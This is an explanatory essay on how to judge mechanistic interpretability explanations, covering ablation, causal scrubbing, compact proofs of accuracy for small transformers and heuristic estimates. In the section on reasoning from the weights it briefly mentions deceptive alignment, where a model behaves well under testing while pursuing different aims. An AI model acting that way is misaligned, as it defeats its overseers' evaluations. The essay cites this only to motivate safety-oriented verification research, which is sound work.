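# Compact proofs and heuristic explanations as formal standards for interpretability

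## Why interpretability lacks a test of a good explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers examine the network's internal calculations as well as its outputs, and try to explain them in a way that a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the goal as intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify low-level details which are fully known but opaque. Researchers have produced many such explanations, but they have no agreed way to tell whether one is correct or complete. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), most studies use ad-hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al.), a long survey, was still proposing a common framework for judging the field's claims.

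Two families of formal test are meant to fill this gap. The first uses compact proofs, and measures how short a proof about the network's performance the explanation makes possible. The second uses heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproven arguments built from the explanation, and measures how well they predict what the network does. Both respond to weaknesses in existing tests.

### Networks, circuits and explanations

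A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually to improve the outputs. Because people don't set the weights by hand, they don't know in advance what procedure the network will follow. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its non-linear function.

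Language models are mostly transformers, which alternate layers of this kind with attention. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token in view to set that token's weight, and copies over a "value" from the tokens with the most weight. The network then scores every possible next token and predicts the one with the highest score. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task.

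*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the simplest real examples. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to untangle. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 edges (non-zero weights). In the earliest layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so the final token receives a number whose sign indicates the right closing mark.

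That is a mechanistic explanation because it identifies the parts, assigns a meaning to the number each one carries, and gives the steps in order. Such an explanation should also support predictions. Gao and colleagues studied a second circuit, which counts how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If the circuit works this way, a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and the model did fail on longer lists.

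### Removing what the explanation ignores

Most researchers check a circuit by ablation. They disable everything outside the explanation and see whether the behaviour persists. Often they also disable the circuit itself to see whether the behaviour breaks down. Gao and colleagues ran both tests.

Knocking out a part means putting some other number where its activation was, and there are several candidates. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a typical way of turning the result into a score:

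faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the whole network − score with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. The same formula applied to the parts outside the circuit measures completeness, which is ideally 0 because nothing useful should remain outside.

The faithfulness score depends a good deal on the choice of replacement. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit's task is to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the name that appears only once. Its faithfulness was 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

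The average also hides large differences between prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes and gave the right answer on the rest. The circuit is therefore a decent account of how to do the task but a poor one of what GPT-2 small does. The mistakes were not just noise. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted combinations of head and position, the share of mistakes reproduced on fresh data rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Much of the missing mechanism could be found, but the usual score had given little indication that it was missing.

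### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most formal version of the ablation test. Ordinary ablation tests only the claim that the parts an explanation omits do not matter, while causal scrubbing also tests the meaning the explanation assigns to the parts it keeps.

The researcher first has to state the explanation precisely, as a diagram of simple steps, each matched to a part of the network. In Redwood's example, a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two checks, and that part C and the third number are irrelevant.

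If this is correct, many activations are interchangeable. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so part A's activation on one should serve just as well on the other. Part C's activation could come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the network's output and work backwards. For each part that the hypothesis treats as important, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on the feature the part is meant to compute.
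3. For the unimportant parts feeding into the same place, draw one input with no restriction and use their activations on it.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for the parts further back, and repeat until reaching the network's own inputs.
5. Run the network on this patchwork of activations, record its loss (a measure of error, so lower is better), and average over many runs.

A correct hypothesis should leave the average loss unchanged. Redwood reports the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where 100% corresponds to the original network's loss and 0% to the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

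Redwood's own explanations were imperfect. For a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses balances, two versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and a version combining all their claims recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, which create more chances to expose an error. Redwood also tested explanations of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The textbook account of how a two-layer transformer does this recovered 35%. Letting information flow through several additional pathways, for example by comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised that to 86%.

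It is unclear what these percentages mean. A few months after publication, one of the method's developers wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shuffling the answers of a very confident model greatly increases its loss, so 0% recovered corresponds to a very high loss. At 72% recovered, the scrubbed parenthesis classifier had a loss of 1.22, while a constant guess that ignores the sequence would have a loss of only 0.573.

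Causal scrubbing can even give a wrong explanation a perfect score. The follow-up post *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a small example. The inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally common, and the correct answer is 1 when the two bits differ. The network returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. To test the false hypothesis that the network returns the second bit, scrubbing holds the second bit fixed and draws the first at random, so the output is random. It is still right half the time, so the average loss does not change and the hypothesis recovers 100%, although the second bit has no influence on this network. The swaps lowered the loss on some inputs and raised it equally on others. Looking at the loss on each input separately would have exposed the problem.

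Incomplete explanations can pass the test in a related way, as Redwood pointed out from the start. Suppose a network relies on a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule where it does not apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. Scrubbing with an explanation that omits them removes this harm, and the resulting gain can offset the loss from omitting a useful mechanism. The test also cannot distinguish a detector of one feature from a detector of another if the two features always occur together in the data, because they permit the same swaps.

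### What a formal standard should deliver

A useful standard should first of all score explanations numerically. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction can be read as a strict yes-or-no relation between a network and a simpler algorithm. But nearly all current explanations are partial or imperfect, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that a yes-or-no test cannot grade such explanations.

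The number should also let readers compare rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Without shared criteria, a reader can only suspend judgement or choose by taste.

Ablation tests and causal scrubbing also fail to penalize size. The whole network, offered as an explanation of itself, passes every ablation test because nothing is left over to ablate. It also passes causal scrubbing, because if every detail matters, no swap that changes anything is permissible, and the loss stays the same. Circuit researchers do report size separately, for instance as the fraction of connections kept, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists among the standard metrics. But they have no rule for weighing size against accuracy. Among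 the automatically discovered circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on the names task, one with 402 connections reproduced 11.8% of the model's errors and one with 6,498 reproduced 41.7%. Without such a rule, we can't tell whether the larger circuit is the better explanation. A standard should penalize length in the same units in which it rewards accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring simplicity, in one version, by the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.

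Finally, a standard needs a way to tell how much remains unexplained and when to stop. The 26-head circuit's score of 0.956 shows how badly a high score can measure completeness.

### Checking, sampling and reasoning from the weights

The formal standards start from the question of how well a network performs on average over all the inputs it might receive. One can answer it by checking every input, sampling inputs, or reasoning from the weights.

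Checking every input gives the exact answer and requires no understanding of the model, but it is infeasible beyond toy sizes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ such inputs, about 16.8 million, and four was the longest input length they could feasibly check exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

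Sampling takes far less compute. Its typical error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples, however large the network, and it is very hard to find a better way to estimate everyday averages. But sampling makes no use of an explanation, so a good explanation doesn't improve the estimate.

Reasoning from the weights means deducing the answer from the numbers inside the network. If the network finds the largest number by giving it most of the attention and copying it, one can check those two facts about the weights and skip most of the 16.8 million sequences. The explanation makes this shortcut possible, so a better explanation should save more computation or give a more accurate answer, and both are measurable.

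The answer can be a proved bound or an estimate. Suppose the part of a network that someone understands gives the correct answer a lead of 3 points, and ten small terms that nobody understands each add something between −1 and 1. A proof is never wrong, but it has to allow for all ten terms being −1 at once, which would turn the lead into a deficit of 7, so here it can't guarantee that the correct answer wins. An estimate can treat the terms as unrelated and evenly spread, in which case they mostly cancel and the correct answer wins about 95% of the time. If someone then points out that the ten terms always move together, the estimate has to be revised to 65%.

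Reasoning from the weights appeals to safety researchers because some failures are too rare for sampling to find. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a widely used model may still receive that input. A million tests without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Barez and colleagues also worry about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under testing while its real aims differ. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that developed heuristic explanations, considers estimating the probability of rare disastrous outputs one of their main uses.

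## A transformer that finds the largest number: the first compact proofs

Gross and colleagues tested compact proofs on the network mentioned above, which reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. They chose an easy task because formal verification takes a lot of work. Engineers have verified very few large pieces of software, and none of those is comparable to a large transformer. So the researchers began with the modest question of whether anyone can reason formally about a network's behaviour with less computation than it takes to try every input.

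The longer-term aim, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), is to benchmark interpretability by asking whether it helps people prove things they care about knowing. In their slides *Compact Proofs*, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) add that researchers can optimize what they can measure, and raise the possibility of a trustworthy automated search for explanations.

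### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Every theorem in the study has the same form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, and f scores the network's output against that answer. E is the average over all inputs, and b is the proved lower bound. In this study f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all 64⁴ inputs are equally likely, so the theorem means that the network's accuracy is at least b. The template also works with other scores and input distributions.

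The proof has a general part and a computational part. The general part describes a procedure, C, that takes the weights of any network with this architecture and returns a number, and it proves that this number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. The computational part is a record of running C on the weights of one particular network to get b.

Most of a proof's length comes from that record. Any reasonable general argument is much shorter than the list of the network's weights, so Gross and colleagues ignore its length and measure how much computation C takes. They report this as a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs) and as a formula for how it grows with the size of the vocabulary and the input. They measure tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

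A researcher uses the mechanistic explanation to decide which shortcuts to build into C, but the proof doesn't assume that the explanation is true. The general argument has to show that the bound stays valid with those shortcuts for any weights, so a wrong explanation gives a low bound but never a false one. Causal scrubbing lacks this protection because it can give a false hypothesis a perfect score.

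The protection comes from what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained parts of the network with whatever values would hurt performance most, rather than with zeros, averages or random samples. If the network still gives the right answer, it would do so no matter what those parts computed. Leaving a part out of the explanation can't improve the score, so gains and losses can't cancel as they do in causal scrubbing.

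It is trivial to prove that the network's accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation but is useless. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but takes a very large amount of computation. An explanation of the network is valuable if it allows a proof that gives a useful bound on accuracy with less computation than running every input.

### How the network finds the largest number

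The network is about as small as a transformer can be, with one attention layer, a single head, and none of the layers of neurons (called MLP layers) that normally alternate with attention. It represents each token as a list of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is under 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

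With so few parts, the output is a sum of contributions along a few routes, and each route reduces to tables of numbers that one can calculate from the weights:

- The attention table is 64 by 64. It gives the score with which the last token in the sequence attends to each possible token. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.
- The copying table is also 64 by 64. It gives the amount that an attended token adds to each possible answer.
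- The direct table, 64 by 64 again, gives what the last token adds to each answer without passing through attention.
- Two smaller tables hold the effects of a token's position in the sequence.

The explanation is that the head gives exponentially more weight to larger tokens and copies whatever it attends to. To check the claim about attention, Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into a sum of rank-one patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The size of each pattern is its singular value. In the attention table, the first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the first pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. That pattern hardly depends on the last token, and it rises steadily with the size of the token attended to.

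Each step up in size adds 1.236 to the attention score on average, so after exponentiation a token gets about 3.4 times the weight of a token one smaller. A 30 gets roughly 77% of the weight it shares with a 29, and over 99% of the weight it shares with a 26.

The evidence for copying is that the entry for "add to the same token" is the largest in its row of the copying table for every token above about 7. Copying therefore fails only among the smallest numbers, and only about one sequence in 10,000 consists entirely of those. The other tables matter little. Setting the positional part of attention to zero changed average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. All 151 networks work in much the same way, so the same procedures could give useful bounds for each.

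### Brute force and the cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the right answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) FLOPs and gives a bound equal to the network's exact accuracy.

The next proof reduces the computation required by a factor of about four million. Gross and colleagues define a pure sequence as one with at most three distinct tokens: the largest token, the last token, and possibly one other. They prove that if the network is right on all the pure sequences related to a given input, it is right on that input too.

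Suppose the largest token is 40, the last token is 12, and the 40 appears once among the first three places. The other two places can hold any tokens from 0 to 39, which makes 3 × 40 × 40 = 4,800 sequences. The proof checks only 40 cases, each with the same smaller token in both free places. If the network passes for 38 of those tokens, it is right on every sequence that fills the free places from those 38, and the proof counts those 3 × 38 × 38 = 4,332 sequences as correct. It counts the rest as errors, even if the network gets them right.

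This works because of a convexity property of attention. Suppose the free places in a sequence hold a 5 and a 9, and some wrong answer has a lead over the right one, which is negative if it trails. If replacing the 9 with a second 5 increases that lead, then replacing the 5 with a second 9 decreases it, and vice versa. The lead for the mixed sequence always lies between the leads for the 5-5 and 9-9 sequences, so the mixed sequence can't be worse than both.

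The theorem pairs each token with the attention score that it actually gets. It assumes the worst about order and position, but these barely affect this network. Without the pairing, the bound would be 0%. Attention outputs a weighted average, which is at its worst when all the weight falls on the worst item, so the proof would have to allow for the head giving the largest token no weight.

The cubic proof goes through every combination of largest, last and third token, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) FLOPs, and on average it proves an accuracy of at least 0.953.

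The compute saved grows quickly with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on variants of the task with 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof gave a bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. This is the study's clearest success, and the answer to the opening question is yes. But the cubic proof uses very little of the explanation, only the split into separate routes and the unimportance of position. It checks the attention and copying tables entry by entry.

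### Sub-cubic proofs

A proof with less than cubic complexity can't check every combination of three tokens, so it has to rely on the explanation of how the network works. Attention falls off so quickly as tokens get smaller that a token well below the largest has little influence, and it hardly matters which token it is. Gross and colleagues therefore choose a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and assume that every token at least that far below the largest is the one that would do the most harm. They count sequences with a closer runner-up as errors. In the network they studied most closely, this step alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as errors.

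Finding the right gaps takes a lot of computation, and the simplest search takes longer than the brute-force proof. Proof length includes only the computation needed to store the gaps and check that they work, not the search, so even a compact proof may take a long time to find.

A sub-cubic proof also has to treat the copying and direct contributions separately, because adding them up for every combination of largest token, last token and possible answer would again take cubic time. The proof can instead find the worst direct contribution over all last tokens and then add that to the copying contribution. But this can make the bound much looser when both contributions depend on something in common. The "mean+diff" trick recovers some of the lost tightness.

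Suppose the right answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want its lowest possible value without going through all three variables at once:

| | f when x = 1 | f when x = 2 | Average of f | Lowest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | −8 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The true minimum is 10 − 8 = 2. If we minimize f and g separately, we get 0 and −8, which suggests that the lead could be −8. That combination is impossible because y would have to be both 2 and 1.

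The trick is to move the average of f over to g. The lowest value of (average of f) + g is 10.5 − 8 = 2.5, and f never falls more than 1 below its average. So the lead is at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is close to the true value and still positive. This works because f changes a lot with y and only a little with x, and the researcher knows where to expect that from the mechanistic explanation. With the trick, the sub-cubic proof gives an average bound of 0.702 for about 2²¹ FLOPs. Without it, the proof takes about as many FLOPs and the bound falls to 0.349.

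Gross and colleagues built 100 sub-cubic proofs by combining variants of such tricks. Many replace the attention table or the direct table with a few simple patterns and then add an allowance for the error. The main results are below, where v is the vocabulary size, k the number of tokens and d the network's width (32 here).

| Proof | Growth in cost | Average bound | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
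|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct route | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention, cheapest error allowance | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

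The simplified versions don't reduce the total computation at this size. Each reduces the work for its own part of the proof, but all of them still calculate the whole copying table, which takes on the order of v²d operations. Some also give vacuous bounds. One that handled the direct route with SVD alone proved an accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million.

### Do shorter proofs reflect more understanding?

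Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs need more mechanistic understanding. They measure understanding by counting unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof relies on the five tables, which hold 12,800 numbers in total, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to require less computation.

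They call this correlation suggestive, and it isn't strong evidence. Most of it comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. Within the sub-cubic group, the pattern is hard to see. For example, the proof with simplified attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic sub-cubic proof but is about twice as long. The two measures also overlap by design, because unexplained dimensions are meant to measure how much a proof has to check by enumeration, and enumeration is a large part of what makes a proof long.

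Their other main conclusion is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds at a fixed length. Here they compared the 151 networks with one another. The simplified proofs treat the attention table as having rank one, and this is more accurate for some networks than for others. The ratio of the first singular value to the second shows how accurate it is. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

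tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, so the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness. The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, and one standard deviation is worth about 2.6 percentage points of tightness. In four other settings, with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

This is a better test than the one with unexplained dimensions, because the length of the proof stays the same. But the result again follows partly from how the bound is computed. That type of proof sets its error allowance from the largest singular value of what the rank-one pattern misses, which is roughly the second singular value of the table. When that value is small, the allowance shrinks and the bound should rise. The result shows that the bound responds to the quality of the approximation, as a standard should, but not that comparing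 bounds would identify the better of two quite different explanations.

Pooling all the proofs reverses the relationship, so that more understanding goes with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Proofs that use more of the explanation are also more compressed, and compression usually loosens the bound. A fair comparison therefore has to hold proof length fixed.

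The standard measures a proof by its accuracy bound and by the compute needed to check it, but has no rule for trading one against the other. The cubic proof gives a bound of 0.953 and takes 2²⁵ FLOPs to check, while the sub-cubic proof gives 0.702 and takes 2²¹, so the standard can't determine which reflects the better explanation. It can rank two explanations only when one does at least as well as the other on both measures.

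### How small errors compound

The bounds get looser mainly because a proof has to allow for the worst case of every small error. Gross and colleagues show this in detail for the attention table, which is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them all out takes a lot of computation, so a short proof instead approximates each matrix by its leading one or two patterns and bounds the effect of the rest.

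What remains is harmless. In the network they studied most closely, the leftovers of the four matrices, multiplied together, change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a token by one is worth about 7, so the error amounts to about a quarter of a step. The difficulty is to prove this without doing the full multiplication:

| Method of limiting the error | Limit | Equivalent in token steps |
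|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of the matrices, then add up the worst row differences | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Multiply everything out, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | 43 | 6 |
| Add up the worst row differences through all four matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Use the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix separately | 2,732 | 390 |

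The methods that keep the matrices separate do badly because they have to assume that errors compound as much as possible. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others. Without information about how two matrices interact, the proof has to allow for the first one producing exactly the input that the second stretches most, and likewise at the next multiplication. This mostly doesn't happen in the real network, but the team found no way to prove that except by multiplying the matrices.

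An allowance of 390 steps makes the bound useless, since no two tokens are more than 63 apart. An allowance of 14 steps leaves a usable but much weaker bound. The proof can then guarantee correct answers mainly for sequences where the largest number is well above the others, and with four random numbers the largest leads by 14 or more only about 39% of the time. The allowance for attention that takes the least compute in the earlier table comes from this kind of calculation, and it lowers the average bound from 0.675 to 0.316.

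Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because the leftover matrices look like random noise. They tested this by replacing the entries with random numbers from the same distribution. The maximum error from the random versions averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the average. The errors are larger for larger tokens. The team guesses that large winning numbers tend to beat the runner-up by more, so training removes less of the noise there. The errors therefore have some structure, though knowing about it would not obviously shorten the proof.

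Gross and colleagues argue that tight bounds are hard to prove because networks are hard to understand, and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability matures. But they speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why random errors fail to compound across layers. If so, even a complete understanding of everything systematic in a network could come with a poor bound, and the standard would penalize good explanations for noise that nobody could explain. They suggest that future work might relax the worst-case requirement to a typical-case one. ARC had already reached that view. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the loosening bounds to illustrate why proof is too strict a standard, and sets them beside an unproven estimate for the same model that comes much closer to its true accuracy.

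### Limits of the study

The copying table is the largest piece that Gross and colleagues could not compress. "The head copies what it attends to" sounds like the simplest part of the explanation, but they found no way to bound the table's behaviour without calculating all of it. By their own standard, this means that the part isn't fully understood. The attempt at a proof exposed a gap that a reader of the informal explanation would have had no reason to suspect.

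The proofs taught little else about the network to the team, who say the work led to no qualitatively new insights. It did confirm some details, for example that the direct route hardly depends on the last token, since replacing each row of that table with the average row barely changes the bound. More awkwardly, a proof could meet the standard without some of the details that a person would find most illuminating. The main attention pattern is nearly constant across last tokens and rises almost linearly with the size of the token attended to. The SVD-based proofs needed only the fact that one pattern dominates, so, as the team note, an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to reveal the rest.

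The proofs also have a small gap, because the general arguments are about exact real numbers while the computer works with rounded ones. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the difference, but they leave this to later work.

The most serious limitation is that the network is so simple. It has one layer with one attention head, and it was trained on an artificial task whose algorithm anyone could guess in advance. It also has no MLP layers, which real language models have throughout and which are much harder to reduce to a few tables. The team next planned to study a one-layer transformer that has an MLP layer and is trained on modular addition.

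## Networks trained on modular addition and group operations: proofs that compare explanations

Later in 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues followed up with *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a study of small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. The numbers run from 0 to 58, and a total of 59 or more wraps around, so 50 + 20 gives 11. The same year, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained on a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. Other researchers had already published two conflicting explanations of those networks, so the paper could test whether proof bounds can distinguish between rival explanations. Jason Gross, the first author of the largest-number study, co-wrote both papers.

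### Modular addition before the proofs

Researchers thought they understood modular addition networks well, and the task had become a standard test case. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer learns to arrange the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a clock face, for example, 3 sits at 90° and 5 at 150°, and their angles add up to 240°, where 8 sits. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, on a handful of circles at once, each with its own frequency. In addition modulo 59, a frequency of 12 means that each step from one number to the next covers 12/59 of a full turn. This is called a Fourier description because it breaks the calculation into waves of different frequencies.

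Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that networks can combine the two points in two ways, which they called the clock and the pizza. In the clock algorithm, the MLP layer multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds the angles directly. In the pizza algorithm, the network first averages the two points. The average of the points at 3 and 5 o'clock lies in the direction of 4 o'clock, and the MLP layer doubles that angle to reach 8 o'clock.

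In both cases the network scores each candidate answer c by how well its point lines up with the result. If k is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are proportional to:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

Both are highest when c is the right answer. But the extra factor in the pizza formula is zero when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, like the 3 and the 9 on a clock face. Their average is then the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so every candidate gets the same score. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

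None of these accounts established how the MLP layer computes its outputs. Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input, which by the standard of compact proofs amounts to having no explanation of the layer. Andrey Gromov gave a formula for a variant with a different activation function, but Yip and colleagues think he offered too little evidence that trained networks follow it.

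### Why an MLP layer is expensive to check

The largest-number network had no MLP layer, so Gross and colleagues could multiply neighbouring weight matrices together and work with the resulting tables. A ReLU between two matrices prevents this because the input determines which neurons are on. Yip and colleagues point out that a stack of m by m matrices without ReLUs reduces to a single matrix with m² numbers, however many layers it has, whereas with ReLUs the numbers in every layer matter.

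Yip and colleagues studied a network with a layer of 512 neurons, each of which reads from and writes to a list of 128 numbers. Running the layer on all 59², or 3,481, pairs of inputs takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, about 230 million. The layer has only about 131,000 weights, and they aimed for a bound whose computation time grows in proportion to that number. They regard this as the theoretical minimum, because proving anything about the weights requires reading them.

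To isolate the MLP layer, the researchers fixed the attention so that the networks always give the two numbers equal weight. These networks learn the pizza algorithm, and the researchers trained them until they gave the right answer for every pair.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

In the network the team studied most closely, the important frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22, and each neuron works mainly at one of them. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the input and over 98% in the output weights. Each neuron also has a phase φ, an angle that shifts the wave it responds to. The phase of its output wave is almost exactly twice that of its input wave, and the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

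Leaving aside the |cos(k(a − b)/2)| factor, which is the same for every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together add this to the score of candidate c:

Σ wᵢ × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

Each term looks like the area of a rectangle. The width is w, and the rest of the term is the height of a curve at the point φ. Adding up rectangles is a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, called numerical integration or quadrature. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches the exact area, which has a simple formula:

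∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, so the layer doubles the angle by estimating this integral.

A made-up layer with 12 neurons, spaced 30° apart, shows how this works. Take a + b = 0 and the correct candidate c = 0:

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
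| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.433 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 each |
| The other seven | 0 | any | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.366 and each rectangle is 2π/12 ≈ 0.524 wide, so the estimated area is 0.715. The exact area is 0.667. The same sum gives 0 for a candidate a quarter-turn away from the right answer and −0.715 for one on the opposite side, so even 12 neurons would rank these three candidates correctly.

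### The bound and what it leaves out

A proof has to bound the error for every a, b and c without trying them all. Yip and colleagues use the fact that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the sampled height by at most twice the distance from the sampling point. The sum of these bounds depends only on the widths and phases of the neurons, so the explanation saves computation by letting the proof cover all inputs in one pass over the neurons.

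However, the limit is crude. In the 12-neuron example it is about 1.64, more than twice the area, although the actual error was 0.05. With 128 evenly spaced neurons it would fall to 0.15. The real network has roughly that many neurons per frequency, but they are unevenly spaced. The results below are relative errors, where an error of 1 is no better than guessing that the area is zero.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
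|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four limits are below 1, so none is vacuous, and they include an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. But they are 10 to 20 times larger than the actual errors. Yip and colleagues explain that crowded neurons partly make up for a sparse stretch next to them, and nobody knows how to account for this cancellation without a lot of computation. Structureless errors cause a similar problem in the largest-number proofs.

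The table also covers only part of the layer. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the bounds apply to the |x|/2 part. The x/2 part integrates to exactly zero, so it has no meaningful relative error. An appendix applies the method to the whole ReLU, where the bounds are much weaker, at 0.55 for frequency 12 and 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34 for the other three. Guessing zero would give an average error of 0.42, so the bound for frequency 12 is vacuous and the others are only slightly better.

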